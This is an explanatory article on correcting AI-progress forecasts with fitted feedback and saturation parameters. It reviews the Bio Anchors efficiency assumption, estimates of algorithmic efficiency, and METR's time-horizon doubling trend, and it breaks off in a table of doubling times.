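# Correcting extrapolations of AI progress with fitted feedback and saturation parameters

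## How a trend forecast works and which parameters can correct it

Many forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are extrapolations. A forecaster measures how fast some quantity has grown in recent years, such as the computing power that developers use to train their models, and projects it forward at the same rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, discusses a family of these forecasts called compute-centric models, which project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and training computation. In early 2026, the central date these models gave for artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, was in the 2030s. The review also found that the field lacks both resolved forecasts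 to score the models against and independent checks on the influential models.

A plain extrapolation fails when the growth rate changes. Growth may speed up because AI helps with the research that improves AI, or slow down because the measure is near a limit. The forecaster may also have the recent rate wrong. A forecast can account for these problems with extra parameters, numbers that the forecaster estimates from recent data and revises as more data arrive. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but finding data that distinguish between possible values of a parameter is much harder, and a small difference in the value can move a forecast by years.

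### From compute to capability

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For the leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026. Developers also get more out of each operation by improving their training methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, relative to a base year. If a level of performance took three units of compute last year and takes one unit this year, efficiency has tripled.

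Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It is the computation a developer using the base year's methods would need to match today's result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier. Efficiency that triples every year for four years multiplies that by about 80, so effective compute rose roughly 800,000-fold.

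To extend the trend, the forecaster multiplies the yearly growth factors. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Natural logarithms simplify this because logarithmic growth rates add. In this example, about 1.6 a year for compute plus 1.1 for efficiency gives 2.7 for effective compute. A logarithmic growth rate of 1.0 a year means multiplying by *e*, or about 2.72, every year.

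A forecast also has to convert effective compute into capability. An interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023 does this with a threshold. It multiplies projected spending on the largest training run by the computation a dollar is projected to buy, which gives physical compute, then multiplies by the projected gain in efficiency to get effective compute. The threshold comes from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's prediction error falls as the model gets larger and trains on more data. Epoch used the formula to estimate how much effective compute a model would need before a human judge had great trouble telling its scientific writing from an expert's. The program draws random values for all these quantities many times and counts how often effective compute has passed the threshold by each year. On the default settings, it gave a 57% chance that AI would change the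 world as much as the industrial revolution did by 2030.

Other forecasters replace the threshold with a continuous function. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a function that maps effective compute to time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability. Forecasters can also leave out compute and extrapolate measured capability over time, which is simpler but hides why the trend might bend.

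The growth rate of efficiency is the least certain input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error, or about 2.5× a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates from 3× to 60× a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains part of the spread. The estimates rely on limited observational data, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change a few estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

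The rate of efficiency gains changes a forecast more when the target is further away. Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. With no efficiency gains, the wait is 4.3 years. If efficiency also grows 3× a year, the wait falls to 2.6 years. At 10× a year it falls to 1.8 years, and at 60× to 1.2. The waits differ little because the target is close and effective compute grows quickly. For a target that needs a million times the effective compute, each wait doubles, and so do the gaps between them.

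### When growth feeds on itself

So far efficiency has grown at a constant rate. Feedback enters when the rate depends on the level already reached. A more efficient AI system does more research for the same money, and that research raises efficiency again. Meanwhile the easy ideas run out, which pulls the other way. One equation covers both effects:

*g* = *c* · *S*^φ

Here *S* is algorithmic efficiency, *g* is its growth rate (the yearly rise in ln *S*), *c* is a constant that sets the pace of growth, and φ is the feedback exponent. If φ is zero, *g* always equals *c* and efficiency grows exponentially. If φ is negative, growth slows as efficiency rises, but it never stops. With φ = −0.5, for example, *S* eventually grows as the square of time.

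If φ is positive, each doubling of *S* takes less time than the one before, by a constant factor of 2^(−φ). Because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, so *S* passes every finite level before a definite date. Solving the equation puts that date 1/(φ*g*) years from now, where *g* is today's growth rate.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, traces the equation to a 1960 article on world population by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, and writes its exponent as *B*. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states the same law in terms of the absolute increase per year, so its exponent *r* equals 1 + φ and the dividing line is at one. Cunningham and colleagues use a total elasticity, the percentage rise in the output of new improvements when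 efficiency rises by 1%, which also equals 1 + φ. They describe growth below the line as fizzling out and growth above it as self-sustaining acceleration.

Economists usually break φ into parts. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* starts from a standard model of innovation in which growth depends on research effort raised to a power λ and slows as past progress accumulates, with β setting how strongly it slows. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort rises in proportion to efficiency, and φ = λ − β. Growth then diverges if λ/β, the returns to research effort, exceeds one. Measured values of this ratio fall both above and below one.

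The forecast can depend heavily on φ. Suppose a forecaster finds that efficiency used to grow at 1.0 a year and now grows at 1.3, and that ln *S* rose by 3 in between (a 20-fold gain). The growth rate rose by a factor of 1.3 while *S* rose by a factor of *e*³, so φ = ln(1.3)/3 ≈ 0.087. The law diverges in 1/(0.087 × 1.3), or about 8.8 years. The next doubling takes a little over six months, and each later one takes 6% less time than the one before. Even with this mild acceleration, infinitely many doublings fit into those 8.8 years.

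A slight error in the recent measurement can change whether and when the law diverges. If the true recent rate is still 1.0, there is no feedback and the law never diverges, but if it is 1.6, the law diverges in about four years.

| Recent growth rate (per year) | φ | Time to divergence | Gain in *S* over two years | Same gain if growth stays at the recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | never | 7.4× | 7.4× |
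| 1.3 | 0.087 | 8.8 years | 19× | 13× |
| 1.6 | 0.157 | 4.0 years | 85× | 25× |

If the recent rate is estimated at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.15, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.6. That error is about 12% of the estimate, which would be good precision for most measures of AI progress. The two-year forecasts are less sensitive to error than the divergence dates. In the middle row, feedback adds only about 40% to the gain from constant growth, so a two-year forecast can be reasonably accurate even if the estimate of φ is fairly inaccurate.

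*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the date when the model diverges to infinity as physicists treat a singularity in their equations, as a sign that some process the model leaves out must take over before then. One candidate is the time between an improved AI system and the better successor it helps to build. If that time cannot shrink towards zero, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never diverges on a finite date.

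The exponent also depends on the units. The same essay uses chess as an example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same years. Algorithmic efficiency has a natural unit, multiples of compute, but the scales that researchers build from benchmark scores don't, so progress that accelerates on one scale can be steady on another.

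### Ceilings

Growth can also slow as it approaches a limit. An S-curve starts out almost exponential, is steepest in the middle and flattens towards a ceiling. It is usually modelled with the logistic curve, in which a quantity *y* with ceiling *K* grows at the relative rate *k*(1 − *y*/*K*). At 1% of the ceiling, this rate is 99% of its initial value *k*, and at the halfway point it is 50%. The ceiling *K* is a saturation parameter. It barely affects the early part of the curve, so early data provide very little information about it. Some measures, such as a model's average error in predicting text, fall towards a floor instead.

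The ceiling on a test marked out of 100 is known in advance, but limits on efficiency and spending have to be estimated. The 2023 model from Epoch AI caps both by replacing an uncapped projection *v* with *L*(1 − *e*^(−*v*/*L*)), where *L* is the limit. The cap lowers the projection by only 5% when it is a tenth of the limit, and by 37% when it equals the limit. The limit on efficiency is a considered guess from an internal poll at Epoch, whose median works out at about five orders of magnitude above the methods of the early 2020s. This limit barely affects a forecast for the next few years, but a forecast for a distant target can depend almost entirely on it.

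A process can have both feedback and a ceiling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models research that gets harder without bound as capability nears the limit of the current approach. Improvements can build on one another for a while, but the growing difficulty later overtakes the feedback and ends the amplification. A forecaster who fits φ during the acceleration and extrapolates from it predicts infinite capability at a finite date, even though capability levels off.

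### Estimating a parameter that drifts

There is little reason to expect φ, or the growth rate itself, to stay the same for decades. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their elasticities may change, for example if a shortage of human researchers or of computers for experiments begins to hold back progress. Forecasters usually compromise by treating such a quantity as slowly varying, meaning constant within the period they fit but free to drift between periods. The parameter must be nearly constant over the data, because otherwise the estimate doesn't describe its value at any particular time, and it must stay nearly constant over the years of the forecast as well. In the example above, the two growth rates are about 2.6 years apart if the law holds, and the forecast assumes that the resulting exponent will hold for another 8.8 years.

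The simplest way to follow a drifting parameter is a moving window. The forecaster fits a straight line to, say, the latest two years of ln *S*, takes its slope as the current growth rate, and repeats the fit as new data arrive. With evenly spaced data, the standard error of the slope is proportional to 1/(*T*√*n*), where *T* is the length of the window and *n* is the number of points in it. Halving the window halves both *T* and *n*, so the error grows by a factor of 2 × √2, or about 2.8. A longer window reduces this error but averages over any change in the growth rate within it.

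In a hypothetical example, each monthly measurement of ln *S* has a random error of 0.3, and the true growth rate jumps from 1.0 to 1.6 one year before the latest measurement.

| Window | Standard error of the slope | Slope it finds on average (truth now: 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.04 | 1.09 |
| 2 years | 0.11 | 1.30 |
| 1 year | 0.30 | 1.60 |

The four-year window produces a precise estimate that barely reflects the change, because a fitted line gives the last quarter of its window only about 16% of the weight. The one-year window is right on average, but a single estimate from it could easily be 1.1 or 2.1. The two-year window yields 1.3, as in the earlier example, although the process never grew at that rate.

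If the change was sudden, a breakpoint fit handles it better. The forecaster fits two straight segments that meet at an unknown date, tries every possible date, and keeps the one with the smallest errors. The acceleration ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in April 2024 in its index of benchmark scores, after which the best score rose 90% faster, a ratio of 1.9. The method is biased towards finding a break, because a search over all dates will find some bend even in pure noise. The forecaster therefore has to penalise the extra parameters or test the bend against simulated data that contain none. The method also assumes that the slope was constant on each side of the break, which is a strong assumption in a field where methods change every year or two.

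A third approach lets the slope follow a random walk. Each month's slope equals the previous month's plus a small random step, and each measurement equals the true level plus noise. The fit depends on the size of the steps relative to the noise. If the steps are zero, the fit is one straight line through all the data; if they are large, the estimate depends mostly on the latest few points. The forecaster can estimate this ratio from the data instead of choosing a window, and old observations lose weight gradually. The forecast's uncertainty also includes changes in the slope after the last observation. The error from these changes grows as the 1.5th power of the distance ahead, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by about 2.8. With only a dozen or two models to fit, however, the size of the steps is itself very uncertain, and the forecaster's prior guess may largely determine the estimate.

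### Three ways to be wrong

Sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from limited and noisy data. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated it for a trend in time horizons by randomly resampling their tasks, runs and models 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. Their 80% interval for the arrival of AI with a one-month time horizon was about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. They added that most of their uncertainty lay outside this interval, in whether the trend would change and whether their tasks resembled real work. Resampling cannot measure either of these, because every resampled dataset comes from the same tasks and years, and every refit assumes a straight-line trend.

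A parameter may also be impossible to estimate because the available data fit several of its values equally well. This is called the identification problem. In the growth law, *g* could rise from 1.0 to 1.3 because of feedback with φ = 0.087, or because companies hired more researchers and raised *c* by 30%, with φ at zero. Both cases produce the same efficiency data, so measuring *S* more precisely can't distinguish them. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion from his own model. The slope of a benchmark trend can't by itself show whether progress is self-amplifying, because large budgets can produce fast progress without self-amplification, and a self-amplifying process can look ordinary at first. He proposes measuring, over several development cycles, how much each gain in AI capability raises later research productivity and how quickly research gets harder.

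The shape of the curve is also hard to identify from data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight candidate curves, from a straight line to one that diverges in finite time, to early data on four measures of capability and scores their predictions of later data. It finds strong evidence of some acceleration on three of the measures, but several of the accelerating curves predict about equally well, and the comparison does not establish a precise growth rate. Curves may give very different ten-year forecasts even when they agree over six months of held-out data.

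Mis-specification, which means fitting a form of curve that does not match the process behind the data, is worse because it may not show in the data. The standard error doesn't account for it, since it is calculated on the assumption that the form is right. The 1960 population article is the classic case. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the growth law with a positive exponent to 24 estimates of world population over some 2,000 years, and found that it diverged on Friday 13 November 2026. As IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts, their curve was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections. Around 1993 the actual population began to fall behind the curve, because birth rates had dropped and the equation had no term for that. More population counts from earlier centuries would have reduced the standard error of the exponent without correcting the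 forecast.

Roodman fitted a version of the law with random shocks to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BCE. The fitted exponent was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median predicted date of divergence was 2047. He notes that divergence would violate the laws of physics, and that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a nearly constant rate for two centuries. He takes the fit as a hint that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory implies, but leaves open whether the instability would lead to a surge in output or a collapse.

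## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and its estimate of algorithmic efficiency

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a report, usually called Bio Anchors, that estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Its median date was 2053, which now looks late to most forecasters. Enough time has passed to compare the report's inputs with what happened, and most of its error comes from one input, the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency.

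### How the report reached a date

Cotra compared the compute needed to train transformative AI with the compute that developers could put into a single training run in a given year. Nobody knew how much compute the training would need, so she used biological comparisons, or anchors. One anchor was all the computation that animal brains had done over evolutionary history. Others started from the computation in a human brain and varied how far ahead the system had to plan, from seconds to years. She weighted and combined the anchors.

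She projected the supply of effective compute from spending on the largest training run, the price of computation and algorithmic efficiency, much as Epoch AI's 2023 model later did. In her forecast, transformative AI becomes affordable in the year effective compute passes the requirement.

Many of these inputs held up. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, although she left out the growing length of training runs. The anchors also caused less error than critics had expected, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor based on a human brain that plans hours to days ahead barely changes the forecast date.

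Errors in the growth rates hurt the forecast's accuracy much more. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, according to the retrospective, which draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox. The measured growth was 10.7× a year, with 3.6× from training compute and 3.0× from algorithmic efficiency. Cotra had expected efficiency to grow about 1.3× a year.

Astral Codex Ten describes the forecast as a matter of crossing about twelve orders of magnitude of compute. At a constant growth rate of 3.6× a year, that takes 21.6 years, and at 10.7× it takes 11.7. Correcting only the efficiency term, from 1.3× to 3×, shortens the 21.6 years to 13, so this one input accounts for most of the difference. By comparison, a tenfold error in the compute requirement moves the date by less than two years at either growth rate. Cotra's own median was later than this simplified calculation gives at 3.6×,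 because she expected growth in spending to slow eventually.

Updating the growth rates moved the forecast more than adding feedback did. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox reran Davidson's model with growth rates that Epoch AI had measured between 2020 and 2025, the date moved to 2030.

### Where the 30% came from

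Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured the compute each one needed to match AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7× a year.

She then lowered the rate because image classification is a narrow task with a clear score that researchers can optimise directly, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative system. Such a system might also need advances on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She ultimately assumed that the compute requirement would halve about every two and a half years, which means efficiency would grow roughly 30% a year. She noted that other readers might reasonably raise the rate instead,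 and that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main parts of the model.

The gap between 1.3× and 3× a year compounds to a 65-fold difference in effective compute over five years, since 1.3^5 is about 3.7 and 3^5 is 243. At 1.3× a year, developers would need 21 years to gain what they would gain in five at 3×.

Cotra's downward adjustment explains only part of this gap. At the unadjusted AlexNet rate, efficiency would have grown 13-fold in five years, so her adjustment accounts for a factor of about 3.6. The remaining factor of 18 is the difference between the AlexNet rate and 3× per year over the same period. Matching AlexNet was an easy target by 2019, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that estimates for computer vision vary about tenfold between easy and hard performance thresholds. Early methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach today's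 best results, so at a hard threshold better algorithms explain nearly all of the improvement.

Early on, the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that the efficiency forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, also argued early that the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for efficiency and prices instead of distributions that change over time. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to transformative AI arriving as early as the median forecast of 2026. A distribution for efficiency growth that included 3× a year would have made early dates much more likely.

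### What forecasters expected in 2022

Cotra was not unusually cautious for the time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on existential risks with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions). One question was how much training efficiency on the AlexNet measure would improve by 2024 and 2030. Rose Hadshar and the institute later converted the answers into yearly rates and entered them in the interactive model that Epoch AI published in 2023.

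| Input or result | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI's default inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–1.7× | 1.6–4.5× |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2065 | 2052 | 2036 |

The forecasters' ranges are 90% intervals and Epoch's are 80% intervals. Spending growth caused the largest part of the difference in dates, closely followed by efficiency. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* started from a later study of computer vision for its efficiency input, which put the historical rate of improvement at 0.4 orders of magnitude, or 2.5×, a year.

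Forecasters who expected slow progress argued that a 44-fold gain is hard to repeat and that a good image classifier must need some minimum amount of compute. They also noticed that nobody had been submitting entries to OpenAI's public leaderboard for efficient training. These are sensible reasons to expect slow gains on AlexNet, but they have little bearing on language models, where developers had much more to gain from efficiency. The forecasters may have answered the question well and still supplied a poor input for the model. The dates in the table are the model's output with their inputs, which differs from their own forecasts. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the model gave 53% with their inputs.

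### Fitting efficiency to published language models

An estimate of algorithmic efficiency based on a single threshold, such as AlexNet's score, depends on which threshold is chosen. Researchers can instead fit a formula to models of many sizes and dates, which in effect averages over thresholds. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains that this fit needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

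Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this for language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a standard scaling law for loss, the average error in predicting text, and added a trend over time:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *N*^(−*a*) · *e*^(−*pt*) + *B* · *D*^(−*b*) · *e*^(−*qt*)

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *t* is the publication date in years after a base year. *E* is a loss that no model can get below. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and finite data. The exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly these errors shrink as developers scale up, and *p* and *q* set how quickly they shrink with time at a fixed scale.

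A year of progress reduces the model-size error as much as multiplying *N* by *e*^(*p*/*a*) and the data error as much as multiplying *D* by *e*^(*q*/*b*). Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency is *p*/*a* + *q*/*b*. Each term divides the rate of improvement at fixed scale by the benefit of scale, so if the fit understates the benefit of scale, it overstates the growth of efficiency.

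The researchers collected more than 400 models with scores on three standard text datasets, and about 231 had all the information the formula needs. They used at most three models from any one paper, so that a few papers with many similar models would not make the result look too certain. They compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. Most versions omitted *E*, because the data could barely determine it and including it hardly changed the efficiency estimate.

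In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), so algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). Epoch AI reports a later calculation on updated data that left the central estimate at about 3× a year but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also tested whether the rate had changed, allowing one change in the trend and trying several years for it. With the change set at the start of 2017, the estimated rate was much faster afterward than before. Other dates produced only small differences, but the data were too limited to rule out a modest acceleration.

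Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, which is larger than the gain between any two models in the dataset. The researchers warned that recent innovations might bring little benefit to small models, in which case the total would not apply at every scale. They could not settle this with their data, because versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted the held-out models nearly as well as the preferred version.

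### Newer estimates and catch-up progress

The 2024 paper covers only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, much of the improvement in AI has come from post-training, which includes teaching models to reason at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute on some benchmarks. Newer efficiency estimates include some of these gains because they are based on benchmark performance instead of loss.

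In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They modelled capability as *k* · ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of scale, and *b* is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, where models in the same generation share a training recipe, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

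This is again a ratio, and *k* is hard to estimate from three families of four models each. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1× to 50×. Estimating *k* from all models at once gave only 2.7×. The researchers expected this estimate to be low, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so fitting one line through all of them attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. A regression on compute and release date together gave 20×. The main method gave 9× when it tracked the models with the best algorithms for their compute instead of the most capable models.

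Other researchers measure catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher tracked the least compute that had reached it over time and fitted a line to the decline. The median rate across scores was 16× a year, and a weighted average was about 60×.

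Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because developers can copy a capable model that already exists. They can train a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique called distillation, or use the larger model to write training data. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. Such gains are useful for forecasting how quickly capabilities spread, but a developer trying to train the most capable model yet has no larger model to copy.

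The catch-up estimates are also noisy, with individual scores giving rates from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The method follows the lowest compute at each score, so a model with underestimated compute can set the trend. A commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result by making later models look efficient. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell to 44× while the median stayed at 16×. The commenter accepted that the two models did not drive the result, but still thought that benchmark-focused training and longer reasoning during use made the estimate too high. Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

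Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed this literature for Epoch AI in 2026. His best guess for all training, including post-training, was 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The last column below shows what each rate would mean if it held for five years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly growth | Range | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
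| Cotra | Assumption for transformative AI | 1.3× | none | 3.7× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | none | 13× |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× | 140× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Most capable models on a benchmark scale | 6× | 1–50× | 7,800× |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 100,000× |
| Scher | Catch-up, overall view | 20× | 2–200× | 3.2 million× |

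Some estimates do cluster near the bottom of this range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists the 2024 result alongside a guess of about 4× a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3× based on falling prices for using AI models. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the price-based estimate concerns running models and the 2024 result concerns pretraining them. Efficiency could easily have improved at different rates in the two.

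### Which models get observed

The 2024 formula treats every model from a given date as equally efficient, although some developers have much better methods than others. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this biases the result if developers' choice of compute depends on the quality of their methods. All the estimates based on published models share this problem, and more data of the same kind would not fix it.

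If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of the benefit of better methods to scale. It then overestimates the value of scale and underestimates efficiency growth. If developers with good methods train smaller models because they need less compute, the bias is reversed. Nobody outside the companies can directly observe the quality of their methods, so the direction of the bias is unknown. Ho accepts the objection and writes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 estimate.

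Estimating *k* within model families, as the 2025 paper does, avoids much of this problem because each family uses one recipe. But it leaves only a dozen models for estimating *k*, the number to which the calculation is most sensitive.

### Gains that depend on scale

Experiments can avoid selection bias because the researchers choose the method and the amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the gains from each change tested separately would have given 21.7-fold. Even with published estimates added for better data and other changes they had not tested, the total gain at small scale was below 100-fold,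 far short of 22,000-fold.

They found most of the missing gain when they increased the scale. The transformer improves faster with added compute than the LSTM, the design it replaced, so its advantage grows with scale. They estimate this advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7 at the 2023 level. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of a total gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1× a year.

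If that is right, much of the measured growth in efficiency came from developers using the same few innovations at larger scales, and the growth rate depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, that use only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

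The 63% annual growth in efficiency accompanies growth in training compute of about 4.1× a year, which implies that the efficiency gain rises roughly as compute to the power 0.35. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, efficiency growth from this source would fall to about 27% a year, and if compute stopped growing, efficiency growth from this source would stop too. A forecast that multiplies separate trends for compute and efficiency, as Cotra's did, leaves out this link. This matters little while compute stays on trend, because both trends continue together, but it makes the forecast too optimistic about progress after compute growth slows.

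The evidence for scale dependence is also limited. The largest experimental models had about 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate far beyond the compute used in the experiments. A small error in the fitted exponent for LSTMs would change the total considerably. The study included no experiments on training data, which may account for much of the progress.

Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that developers' gains have come mainly from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea at small scale by combining old and new training methods with old and new datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer datasets contributed more than the newer methods. But small experiments may understate the newer methods' contribution if their benefits grow with scale, as the transformer's did.

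Better data could also explain why capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. Epoch AI observed this improvement, which is hard to account for if most gains depend on scale. If better data is the reason, efficiency could keep growing through a slowdown in compute for as long as developers can find or generate such data.

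## METR's time-horizon trend and its changing doubling time

Because algorithmic efficiency is hard to measure, some forecasters extrapolate capability directly. The best-known such trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date and summarises the growth as a doubling time. Its first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months, and its estimates for recent models range from three to just over four months.

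### From task results to a doubling time

METR first estimates a horizon for each model. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One of the harder ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a logistic regression related its success to task length:

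*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 0.86, the model succeeds on 64% of half-hour tasks and 36% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.8 and 1.

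The second stage fits a straight line to the natural logarithm of *h* against release date. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the line's slope. For leading models from 2019 to early 2025, it was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. Over that period the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The slope is more reliable than any single horizon, because a sample of tasks that happens to be easy for AI lengthens every model's horizon by a similar factor, which raises the line without changing its slope.

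*Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, which Thomas Kwa published in METR's *Notes* in January 2026, responds to some misinterpretations of the measure. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also explains what the measure leaves out. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an experienced employee. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, so it is not 50% on every one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

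### How the estimate fell

The first paper showed signs of faster growth. The horizon of o3 was well above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006), and the models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by then was plausible, and concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not made a very large jump.

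In January 2026, METR revised its task set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR used the new set to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 models.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
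| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

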